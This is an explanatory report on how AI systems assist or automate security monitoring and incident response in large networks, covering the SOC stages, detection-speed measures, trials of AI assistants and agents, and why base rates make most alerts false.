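# AI-Run Security Monitoring and Incident Response in Large Networks

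## How a large network is monitored and defended

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer network, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. Large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or pay an outside firm to run one. Software has long collected and sorted records of network activity, while human analysts watched the network and judged what the records meant. AI systems now do part of this work, either assisting analysts or replacing them, and some organisations let these systems cut off a machine or an account before anyone has looked at the case.

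The example network is an invented organisation with 20,000 devices. It produces a million events a day, where an event is one recorded action, such as a login or the opening of a file. Twenty of those events, or one in 50,000, are malicious. A million events a day is a low volume by the standards of big companies. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of central log stores that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

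At 03:12, someone logs in to a payroll clerk's account from a country where the clerk has never worked. Two minutes later, they open folders on a file server that the clerk seldom uses. Someone may have stolen the password, or the clerk may be logging in while on holiday. The security operations center (SOC) has to find out which, and its work has five stages: collecting telemetry, raising an alert, investigating it, deciding what to do, and acting.

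### Collecting telemetry

Telemetry is the stream of records that devices, accounts and network links send to the monitoring system. For the clerk's login, the login service logs the account, time and network address, the file server logs which folders the clerk opened, and a firewall logs the connection. The SOC sends these records to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, a central log store that also searches and compares them, so that analysts don't have to gather them from each machine.

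This step relies almost entirely on fixed rules, which translate each product's log format into a common one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one log that uses the field name "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress". The rules also align timestamps from different time zones, because otherwise the file access might appear to come before the login.

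People decide what data to collect, and whatever they leave out is missing from every later stage. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that check passwords and permissions. If the clerk's login went through one of the other two, the SIEM would hold no record of it from that server for an analyst or an AI model to find. AI has played a small part in collection so far, but that is changing. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older monitoring, which applies fixed thresholds to chosen data streams, with agents that, when a first finding warrants it, start monitoring related users and machines and fetch more logs.

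Some of the most detailed telemetry comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each device that records which programs start, which files change and which connections open. EDR can also raise an alert, stop a program or cut its device off from the network, so a single product may be involved in most of the five stages.

### Raising an alert

An alert is a notice from a detector that some activity matches a rule or looks unusual. For example, a rule might fire whenever an account logs in from a country it has never logged in from before, whether the person logging in is a thief or the account's owner on holiday. Someone has to write each rule, and large enterprises keep hundreds or thousands of them.

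A statistical anomaly model estimates from past records what is normal for each account and scores departures from that, so nobody has to describe the suspicious pattern beforehand. The simplest version takes the mean and standard deviation of some count, such as files opened per hour, and raises an alert when a new value is too many standard deviations from the mean. If the clerk's account averages 12 files an hour with a standard deviation of 4, a limit of four standard deviations puts the upper threshold at 28. Newer models learn from many features at once (hour, place, device, the order of actions), but they share the basic weakness that much unusual behaviour is innocent. A baseline of normal activity also takes at least several weeks to build, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that the activity of an intruder already inside the network during those weeks may be included in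 the baseline as normal.

People write the rules, set the thresholds and retune both as the network changes. Users also report problems they notice. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of SOC staff surveyed said user reports trigger a response from their team, compared with 78% for automated SIEM alerts and 86% for alerts from software on devices.

### Investigating the alert

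SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 does triage, which means deciding whether to close a new alert or escalate it to tier 2 for deeper investigation. Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders who have set off no alert. A mistake at tier 1 is hard to recover from because a closed alert may receive no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*).

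A tier 1 analyst who received the clerk's alert would look up the account's earlier logins, check whether anyone approved the second login step on the clerk's phone, see who else had used that network address, and perhaps call the clerk. Fixed rules can do the lookups in advance and attach the results to the alert, but they run the same lookups for every alert of that type, whatever the first lookup finds. Statistical models rank the queue and group alerts that probably belong to one intrusion.

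An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as log searches, to finish a task. Given the clerk's alert, it might first search a month of logins and find none from that country. It might then search for other accounts that used the same address, find failed logins for several colleagues within the hour, and check the file server to see what the visitor copied. If the first search had instead shown the clerk's phone connecting from the same city for three days, the agent might sensibly have checked the leave calendar next. Tsegai and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier automation by this ability to choose each step based on what they have found so far. An older pipeline may use a lot of context, but it follows a procedure its designers set in advance and does not search for more evidence when it has too little.

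Many systems fall between the two. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes several coordinated language models that query the logs and interpret the results within a more defined pipeline than a fully autonomous agent would follow. Agents also differ in how much freedom they have. Of five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared, the simplest makes a few tool calls and answers in one pass, while another, ReAct, uses each search result to guide its next action.

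### Deciding and acting

The SOC now has to decide whether the login is an attack and how to respond. An experienced analyst considers how the response would affect the business. Disabling a payroll account the day before payday could delay wages, but leaving it active could let an intruder keep using it. A fixed rule can also decide, for instance by disabling any account whose anomaly score passes a limit. An agent produces a verdict with written reasons, which an analyst can inspect and override. The organisation chooses whether the verdict serves as advice, waits for a person's approval or takes effect at once.

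Containment is any action that limits an attack, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. An analyst can do it by hand from an administrator's console. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) automates it by running a playbook, a predefined set of steps for a given kind of event. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the possible steps. A playbook for the clerk's login might end the open sessions, reset the password and open a case for tier 2. An agent with access to the same controls can choose and order the steps to suit the case, including combinations that no playbook contains.

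If a badly configured SOAR platform wrongly classifies ordinary behaviour as an incident, it may isolate the user or system and interrupt the service that depends on them.

### The four possible outcomes

Every event is either part of an attack or harmless, and the SOC either treats it as an attack or does not. This gives four possible outcomes, illustrated here with the clerk's login and the example network's daily totals.

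| | Treated as an attack | Treated as harmless, or never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** (20 events a day) | True positive: a thief has the password, and the SOC disables the account | False negative: a thief has the password, and the analyst closes the alert or no alert fires |
| **Harmless activity** (999,980 events a day) | False positive: the clerk is on holiday and loses access | True negative: the clerk is on holiday and keeps working |

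The table applies separately to each decision in the process, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which decision it measures. For example, a detector can score a true positive by raising an alert on the stolen password, and triage can then produce a false negative by closing the same case.

Some false positives are what Tsegai and colleagues call "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that environment. The clerk on holiday is an example, and only local knowledge, from a leave record or a phone call, resolves it. In the right-hand column, a true negative and an unnoticed attack look the same because neither produces an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a failed SIEM query often returns no report, which staff can mistake for there being nothing to report. Because harmless events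 outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one in the example network, even rare mistakes in the bottom row can produce more alerts than all the real attacks together.

### Automating and centralising one stage at a time

"Automated" describes a single stage better than a whole SOC. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which covers human operators and machines of all kinds, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that designers can automate four functions to different degrees, from fully manual to fully automatic. These functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the five stages used here, raising an alert and investigating it both belong to analysis.

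The example network could collect its logs automatically, raise alerts by rule, have an agent investigate, and leave the decision to a person, whose approval starts a SOAR playbook. Alternatively, its EDR software could block a suspicious program within moments, and an analyst could determine afterwards whether the block was justified. Both arrangements use automation heavily, but only the first requires a person to approve the action before it takes effect.

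Similarly, data, decisions and the power to act can each be centralised separately. The example network might gather every office's logs in one SIEM while analysts in each office judge their own alerts. Or one team might judge all the alerts but leave local administrators to disable accounts. The logs could also stay in the offices while any of the 20,000 devices can be isolated from one console.

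Outsourcing often divides access to data, decision-making and the power to act between organisations. Crowley describes organisations that hire an outside firm for first-line triage, with the firm escalating to internal staff. The firm must see the data and makes the first decision, but the client can keep the power to disable accounts. Technical design can also separate these functions. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests placing the SIEM in a segregated enclave that accepts only incoming log traffic, which protects the records, but adds that a SOAR platform in the same enclave may have less opportunity to act. Central log storage and central response therefore need different connections to the rest of the network. They also carry different risks, since a breach of the log store exposes everyone's records, while a bad command from the response console can reach every device.

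Many security operations centres (SOCs) centralise at least their monitoring. In Crowley's survey, 33% of respondents had a single centralised SOC, the most common arrangement, and 24% used cloud-based SOC services. Respondents expected the cloud share to reach 34% within twelve months, although over the past three years more respondents had planned such a move than had made one.

### From Denning's model to AI agents

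Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper "An Intrusion-Detection Model" supplied the idea behind much of this work, which is that misuse of a computer shows up as abnormal use. A program can therefore look for misuse by comparing each user's recorded actions with a statistical profile of that user's past behaviour. The test with means and standard deviations described above is one of several in the paper. In the 1990s, detectors that match network traffic against signatures of known attacks became widespread, but they were poor at catching new attacks. SIEM products combined the output of many detectors in the 2000s. EDR and then SOAR followed in the 2010s, along with machine-learning models trained on far more data than Denning had. From 2023, vendors added language-model assistants that summarise alerts and turn plain-language questions into log queries. Agents that investigate across several tools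 came next. The research firm Gartner first included them in its yearly chart of security technologies in 2025, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026).

By mid-2026 most SOCs used AI of some kind. Of the 444 people who answered Crowley's main survey, 79% said their SOC used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% said the tools were part of a defined workflow. The other users were mostly individual analysts with no agreed way to check a tool's output. The 79% figure covers everything from anomaly-detection models to chatbots in a browser tab, so it reveals little about the use of agents.

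Estimates of the use of AI agents vary widely. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey with more than 1,500 respondents, 67% said their organisation's security tools included agentic AI. Gartner, as Dropzone AI reports it, puts the market penetration of AI agents for SOCs at 1% to 5%. Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. Gartner's figure covers stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools. Gartner counts AI assistants built into a single product separately, at 20% to 50%, and says many features sold as "agents" belong in that category. Darktrace acknowledges that some respondents may have misidentified the types of AI they use. Dropzone AI sells SOC agents and has no obvious reason to understate their use, so the low figure deserves some weight, at least for stand-alone agents.

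The use of AI agents is growing fast from that small base. It rose 118% in one year, according to the SOC-CMM 2026 survey of SOC maturity, as reported by The Hacker News (2026). But only about 10% of SOCs reported excellent value from AI, while 19% reported good value and the remaining 71% reported some value or none.

Few organisations let AI act alone. In Darktrace's survey, 14% allowed it to take some remediation actions independently, 70% required a person's approval, and 13% let it only recommend actions. Among chief information security officers, 18% said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work closer to the alerts and may have the more accurate picture.

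For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners in 17 organisations, all of whom had some experience with language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising intelligence about attackers, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis, citing shallow technical depth and poor knowledge of the organisation. They blamed the models less than their own SOCs, which they considered unready, and many felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these judgements concern models much weaker than those on sale by the end of 2026. Better models would still need to be given local knowledge, such as whether a payroll clerk is on holiday.

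## Detection speed: people and AI compared

Claims about the speed of network defence use at least six measurements, and a large gain on one can leave the others unchanged. For example, an AI agent may take one minute to finish an investigation that takes an analyst thirty, but an intruder who set off no alert stays in the network as long as before.

### Six clocks

Suppose a thief did steal the payroll clerk's password. The thief logs in at 03:12 and a rule raises an alert at 03:13. The day shift doesn't open the alert until 08:40, and the analyst needs 30 minutes to conclude that it is an attack. When the analyst disables the account at 09:25, the thief has been on a colleague's computer since 03:41.

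| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first alert | the intruder acts | a detector raises an alert | 1 minute |
| Waiting time | the alert appears | someone opens it | 5 hours 27 minutes |
| Time to investigate | someone opens the alert | they reach a verdict | 30 minutes |
| Time to containment | the alert appears | the account stops working | 6 hours 12 minutes |
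| Dwell time | the intruder gets in | someone recognises the intrusion | 5 hours 58 minutes |
| Breakout time | the intruder gets in | the intruder reaches another machine | 29 minutes |

An AI agent that opened the alert at once and investigated it for one minute would reach its verdict at 03:14, nearly six hours earlier than the analyst. Only 29 minutes of that gain come from quicker investigation, and the rest comes from not leaving the alert in a queue.

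A SOC can read waiting, investigation and containment times from its own records. Dwell time and breakout time are harder to measure because someone has to reconstruct the intrusion from whatever evidence is left. Most published figures come from security companies that do this for their clients, so the figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found.

Similar-sounding figures can also measure different things. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) cites the security firm Mandiant's median dwell times for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024: 20 days when the victim found the intruder and 32 days when an outsider did. It also cites an IBM figure that breaches found internally were 61 days shorter than those the attacker disclosed. IBM's figure covers the whole life of a data breach, so the 12-day and 61-day gaps aren't estimates of the same quantity.

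When a detector already recognises an attack, ordinary automation can contain it in about half a minute without a language model. *IoTEdu* (2025) reports ten tests on a campus network of connected devices. The network monitor Zeek detected an attack after 12.1 seconds on average, and the attacker lost access 28.6 seconds after starting. The largest delay, 16.8 seconds, came from the software that passed the detection to the firewall.

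### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software, put the average breakout time of criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025. It called this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry.

These figures come from CrowdStrike's own tracking of more than 280 named adversaries. They cover criminal intrusions but not state espionage, and they exclude intruders who never reach a second machine, since those have no breakout time. The average is also a poor guide to the typical case, because a few slow intruders can raise it well above the median.

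Many criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which may steal data or deploy ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the firm's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, found that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22 seconds is the time from infection until a second group has a way in, which it may not use until later. Groups used to sell access on underground markets, which took hours. Now the first group often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. This makes minor alerts more urgent. After a fake browser update on one laptop, defenders used to have some hours before a more dangerous group took over, and now they may have none. Mandiant's announcement of the report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher,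 2026), states that an earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of ransomware intrusions in 2025, twice the share of the year before.

CrowdStrike and Google, which owns Mandiant, both sell cyber defence, and alarming figures help to sell it. Neither publication includes the case records outsiders would need to check the figures. Still, the two firms see many real intrusions, and the direction of the change is plausible even if the exact figures reflect their choice of clients and cases.

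A 30-minute investigation is too slow to stop an attacker moving at CrowdStrike's average pace. If an analyst had opened the clerk's alert the moment it appeared, the verdict would have come at 03:43, two minutes after the thief reached the second computer. This comparison is the basis of the argument that machines must act alone, but a faster verdict does not by itself produce a faster response. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) argues that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time, so an analysis that takes less than a minute is a small part of the total. The paper offers this as a judgement about typical practice and does not measure it.

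### Trials of analysts with AI help

The best-controlled evidence comes from randomised trials, and companies with a product to sell have supplied most of it. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports Microsoft's own trial of its language-model assistant for security staff. All participants worked in the same Microsoft console, but only half had the assistant. The researchers gave everyone a simulated ransomware attack and email fraud, and timed them on four tasks: summarising the incident, explaining the attacker's scripts, answering questions about what had happened, and choosing a response.

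The trial covered 149 novices and 147 professionals. With Copilot, novices were 25.9% faster and professionals 23.1% faster than their unaided counterparts. Both percentages hold accuracy constant. Edelman and colleagues estimated how an unaided person's time varied with their score, then predicted how long the unaided group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, so both percentages compare real times with predicted ones. The adjustment is reasonable because many unaided novices seem to have given up and guessed, which is quick. In the raw data, the unaided novices finished only five minutes later than those with Copilot.

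Novices who had used Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, more than seven times the raw difference. This is a good reason to distrust any study that relies on people's own estimates of how much time a tool saves.

With Copilot, professionals wrote incident summaries 46.2% faster but took 26.3% longer to choose a response, the task closest to containment. Edelman and colleagues suspect that Copilot's loading time, often more than 20 seconds, caused the delay, since the response task was by far the shortest. The trial ended in January 2024, so its exact figures are for a product and models that are now almost three years old.

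A newer trial reported larger gains. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, compared analysts who used Dropzone AI's investigation agent with analysts who worked by hand. The alliance randomly assigned 148 participants in July and August 2025, according to its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Each investigated two alerts, one about a publicly accessible Amazon storage bucket and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account service. Those with the agent finished the first 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

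In its headline, the alliance also calls AI-assisted analysts "22-29% more accurate", which understates the result because most readers would take those figures as relative improvements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's follow-up article, *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of assisted analysts reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of the others. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The gaps are 29 and 22 percentage points, or relative improvements of about 43% and 35%.

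The same article reports that the completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second among unaided analysts, and by 16% among assisted ones. The alliance attributes the difference to fatigue, though two alerts are not much work. If everyone took the alerts in the same order, a second alert that was harder to investigate by hand would produce the same pattern.

Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project. The alliance says the company had no influence on the content, and the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. The trial's design limits the result more than the funding does. Dropzone AI notes that both alerts had already passed first triage, so the trial did not test how a long queue is sorted or how long alerts wait in one.

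*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a third trial, in which 167 security analysts each received a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. A second group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group received the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know about the agent.

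Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as the unaided group, but they went through the whole queue only 11% faster, a difference small enough to be chance. The 6.5 figure assumes that analysts never look at emails the agent has judged harmless, which is how the product normally works. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this skipping and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The factor fell to 3.1 when the agent was assumed to be less accurate and the queue to contain more malicious emails. Analysts who skip the emails judged harmless will miss any malicious ones among them.

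Microsoft (2026) has since cited "independent" randomised studies of this agent, with an accuracy gain that matches Bono's. Bono works at Microsoft.

### Measurements from working SOCs

Participants in a trial have one task and no interruptions. Evidence from daily work is scarcer. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey had tested AI alert screening in production or in the field.

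The largest set of live data again comes from Microsoft. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used records of 95,522 incidents to compare how resolution times changed at 89 organisations that adopted Copilot and 88 similar ones that did not. By the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. They were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

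The delay may mean that teams need time to learn the tool, or that something else changed, such as a bigger budget that paid for both Copilot and more analysts. Bono and colleagues therefore report an association and do not claim to have shown a cause. They measure time from when an analyst first opens an incident, which leaves out the wait before that. Their average also excludes incidents that nobody opens, and they cite an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved.

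*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare field measurement made without a vendor's involvement. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the study. Two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report. In the final four months, six other analysts used it on 108 live tickets. The median time from loading a ticket to closing it was 11.5 minutes, including any interruptions.

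No system recorded how long tickets took by hand, so Banstola and colleagues asked three analysts for estimates. One analyst had a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and estimated 15 without it. Another had a median of 9.9 minutes and estimated 10 to 20. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes and estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the agent would have saved this analyst time only if most of the tickets were complex. Banstola and colleagues put the overall saving at 30% to 50%. A real saving seems likely, but its size is uncertain because the times without the agent are estimates, the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

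For the first four weeks, the analysts hardly used the tool because they did not trust lookup results that a language model had typed out. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then made the tool attach a screenshot of each source page, and later changed the report layout. These changes let analysts check the investigation at a glance but did not alter the investigation itself. In the final four weeks, after both changes, the analysts used the tool on 47.9% of tickets.

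Time spent checking and correcting a language model's output can cancel out a modest time saving. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) concludes that language models save 22% to 30% of the time in security operations, apparently based on the two Microsoft productivity studies from 2024. It adds that this evidence does not isolate the time spent correcting wrong output. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes by hand and 22.5 with a model's help, a saving of 25%. If the assisted attempt is wrong, the analyst must still do the 30-minute job after spending 22.5 minutes. If a share q of attempts need a full redo, the average time is 22.5 + 30q minutes, so the saving disappears once q reaches one in four, or sooner if the wrong answers also mislead the analyst.

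Larger savings require the agent to do the whole investigation. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Tencent, describe such a system in *SherAgent*. It processed 53,849 alerts over several months at a large internet company. The agent traces an alert back through the logs to where the attacker got in, in less than four minutes and at a cost of under $0.10. The company's practitioners estimated that the same work takes 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Switching to another language model cut the agent's average time from 185 seconds to 109, but the agent then completed fewer investigations correctly.

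### The backlog

The example network's detectors raise 10,000 alerts a day. Investigating all of them takes 5,000 analyst-hours a day at 30 minutes each (10,000 × 30 ÷ 60), or about 167 machine-hours at one minute each. The 30-minute and one-minute figures match a claim about Google's security agents that SC Media repeats without giving measurements. The table also includes times based on the studies above, with "61% faster" taken to mean 61% less time.

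| Who investigates | Minutes per alert | Hours of work a day | Needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts by hand | 30 | 5,000 | 625 analysts on eight-hour shifts |
| Analysts with 25% time saved | 22.5 | 3,750 | 469 analysts |
| Analysts with 61% time saved | 11.7 | 1,950 | 244 analysts |
| Agent alone, at four minutes | 4 | 667 | 28 agents running all day |
| Agent alone, at one minute | 1 | 167 | 7 agents running all day |

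No organisation with 20,000 devices employs 244 people to read alerts, let alone 625. The kind of assistance the trials measured would make each analyst more productive but still leave most of the queue unread. A team of ten working a total of 80 hours a day can investigate 160 alerts by hand, or 213 if assistance cuts the time per alert by 25%. If the team worked by hand in strict order, it would take about two months to reach the last alert from the first day.

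Real SOCs avoid this by merging duplicates, suppressing noisy rules and ranking the remaining alerts. At the company Li and colleagues studied, filters reduced thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds that needed a person. Nobody looks at the alerts below the cutoff, some of which may be real attacks. An agent cheap enough to run on every alert removes the need for a cutoff, which is probably its largest advantage in speed. At Li and colleagues' upper figure of $0.10 each, 10,000 investigations a day would cost $1,000.

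People can still become the bottleneck later in the process. If the agents escalate 2% of the alerts, the analysts receive 200 cases a day. At 30 minutes each, those cases take 100 hours, but the team of ten has only 80 working hours a day.

### Why faster triage may not shorten dwell time

When an intrusion raises an alert, its dwell time is the time to the first alert, plus the time the alert waits for review, plus the time the investigation takes. AI triage shortens the last two. In the clerk's case, the first alert took one minute, and the wait and investigation took the rest of the six hours. An agent could have cut the total to two minutes.

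Suppose the intruder had entered through a VPN gateway, the device that lets staff connect from home. Such devices often cannot run EDR software, and many organisations do not collect their logs. If the intruder then uses valid passwords and the network's own administrative tools, detection rules may not fire for months. Until one does, there is no alert to triage, so it makes no difference whether triage would take one minute or thirty.

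Mandiant's data are a rough test of whether AI speeds up detection. Its global median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, while AI tools were spreading through SOCs. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Faster triage should help least in these cases, because a fraudulent employee logs in with an account that the company issued, and the spies often hid in network devices outside the reach of EDR.

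Over the same year, the share of intrusions that victims first detected themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Outsiders such as the police or security firms gave the first warning in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%, often by demanding a ransom. The median dwell time lengthened even though internal detection improved, and a change in the mix of cases can explain both.

For example, suppose eleven intrusions have dwell times of 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 25, 60, 122 and 122 days. The median is the sixth value, 11. If another espionage case of 122 days replaces the one-day case, the median rises to 14, although the victims found the other ten intruders no later than before.

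Better triage could even raise the published figure, which covers only the intrusions that Mandiant investigates. If an agent stops the one-day intrusion within minutes, the victim may never call Mandiant, and the median of the ten remaining cases is 12.5 days. Mandiant does not report which victims used AI, so it is unknown whether this happened in 2025. The rise shows that the spread of these tools has not been enough to bring the overall figure down, but it isn't evidence that AI triage failed.

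Faster triage can shorten dwell time when an alert fired but nobody had time to look at it. Mandiant advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent because of the 22-second handover, and few teams could do that by hand. Faster triage may also free analysts to search for intruders who have raised no alert. One of the university analysts told Banstola and colleagues that the agent left more time to investigate each ticket in depth. Finding intruders on unmonitored devices first requires more telemetry.

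Late detection also makes the investigation harder, however fast the investigator is, because logs may be gone by then. In Mandiant's cases, intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies install on network devices, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Li and colleagues traced 61.8% of their agent's wrong results to logs that had already expired.

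## Why most alarms are false

The example network's detectors raise about 10,000 alerts a day, although only 20 of its million daily events are malicious. When attacks are this rare, even a detector that is right 99% of the time raises mostly false positives, because it checks far more harmless events than malicious ones.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. This report's example network is far larger but has the same proportion of malicious events, 20 in a million.

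### Calculating precision

Precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of events that are malicious. The detection rate *d* is the share of malicious events that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless events that it flags. Flagged attacks therefore make up *b* × *d* of all events, and flagged harmless events make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Bayes' rule divides the flagged attacks by everything flagged:

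precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the example network's detector flags 99% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 19.8 of the 20 malicious events and 9,999.8 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Its precision is 19.8 ÷ 10,019.6, or 0.2%, so about one alert in 506 is for a malicious event.

The difficulty is easier to see in odds. Before any alert, the odds that an event is malicious are 1 to 49,999. An alert multiplies those odds by *d* ÷ *f*, which is 99 here, raising them to only about 1 to 505. For an alert to be as likely real as false, the detector would have to be about 50,000 times as likely to fire on a malicious event as on a harmless one. With a detection rate of 99%, that requires a false-positive rate near 0.002%.

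| False-positive rate | False positives a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Catching more attacks barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 20 attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless events would also have a precision of 0.2%. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, cutting the detection rate from 99% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the factor limiting a detector's performance is its ability to suppress false alarms. In the tests published by 2000, a few detectors came close to the false-positive rate he required, but several had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

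The same rule applies at triage, where 0.2% of alerts are real attacks. For half of all escalations to be real attacks, triage can wrongly escalate only about 0.2% of false alerts. An AI agent tested for *SIR-Bench* (2026) treated 27% of false alerts as real.

### Accuracy figures

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The detector above has an accuracy of 99%. A detector that never raised an alert would find no attacks, but its accuracy would be 99.998%, because 999,980 of every million events are not attacks.

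A precision figure from a laboratory test can mislead just as badly. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, the same detector would flag 990 attacks and 10 harmless events. Its precision would be 99%, though only the base rate has changed.

Realistic base rates are rare in research data. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) uses eight sets of alerts in which the share caused by attacks ranges from about 0.5% to 98%. On the set with the highest share, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 98%. The researchers excluded another set, in which only two of 130,000 alerts came from the attack, because two cases would make the results unstable. The exclusion was statistically sound, but that set probably looks the most like a working SOC's queue.

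### Moving the threshold

When a detector scores events, raising its alert threshold reduces false positives but makes it miss more attacks.

Suppose a detector scores all million events on the scale used earlier for the clerk's files. Scores for harmless and malicious events each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, but harmless events average 12 and malicious events average 28.

| Alert above a score of | Attacks caught, out of 20 | False positives a day | Precision |
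|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 22,750 | 0.09% |
| 24 | 16.8 | 1,350 | 1.2% |
| 28 | 10.0 | 32 | 24% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 92% |

To reach 50% precision, the threshold has to be a little above 29, and the detector then catches only about seven of the 20 attacks. Real detectors may do worse, since harmless activity often has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. Raising the curve requires more information or better use of the existing information.

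The best point on the curve depends on how serious each error is and how many alerts the team can handle. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) therefore treats triage as a choice of what to escalate when capacity is limited and one error is more serious than the other. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) reports that Microsoft's incident-grading model, an example of a cautious setting, has a precision of 87% but a recall (the share of relevant cases found) of only 41%.

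### False alarms, benign triggers and failed attempts

Analysts often call any alert that needs no response a "false positive", which lumps together alerts with different causes and remedies.

In a false alarm, the detector is wrong about what happened. If a faulty location database places the clerk's home IP address abroad, the foreign-login rule fires when the clerk logs in from home, and someone has to fix the database. In a benign trigger, such as the clerk's holiday login, the rule correctly detects a foreign login, and resolving the alert requires knowing that the clerk is travelling. In a failed attempt, an attacker abroad guesses the clerk's password wrong. The activity is malicious, but there is no intruder to remove, and automatically blocking the attacker's IP address may be enough.

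Some alerts are hard to classify as true or false. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed an analyst whose client sold furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command, so every sale set off the alert for a database attack. The rule matched the text it was written to match, but nobody had sent a command.

For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The 99% in the title comes from one analyst's remark in an interview, not from a measurement. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

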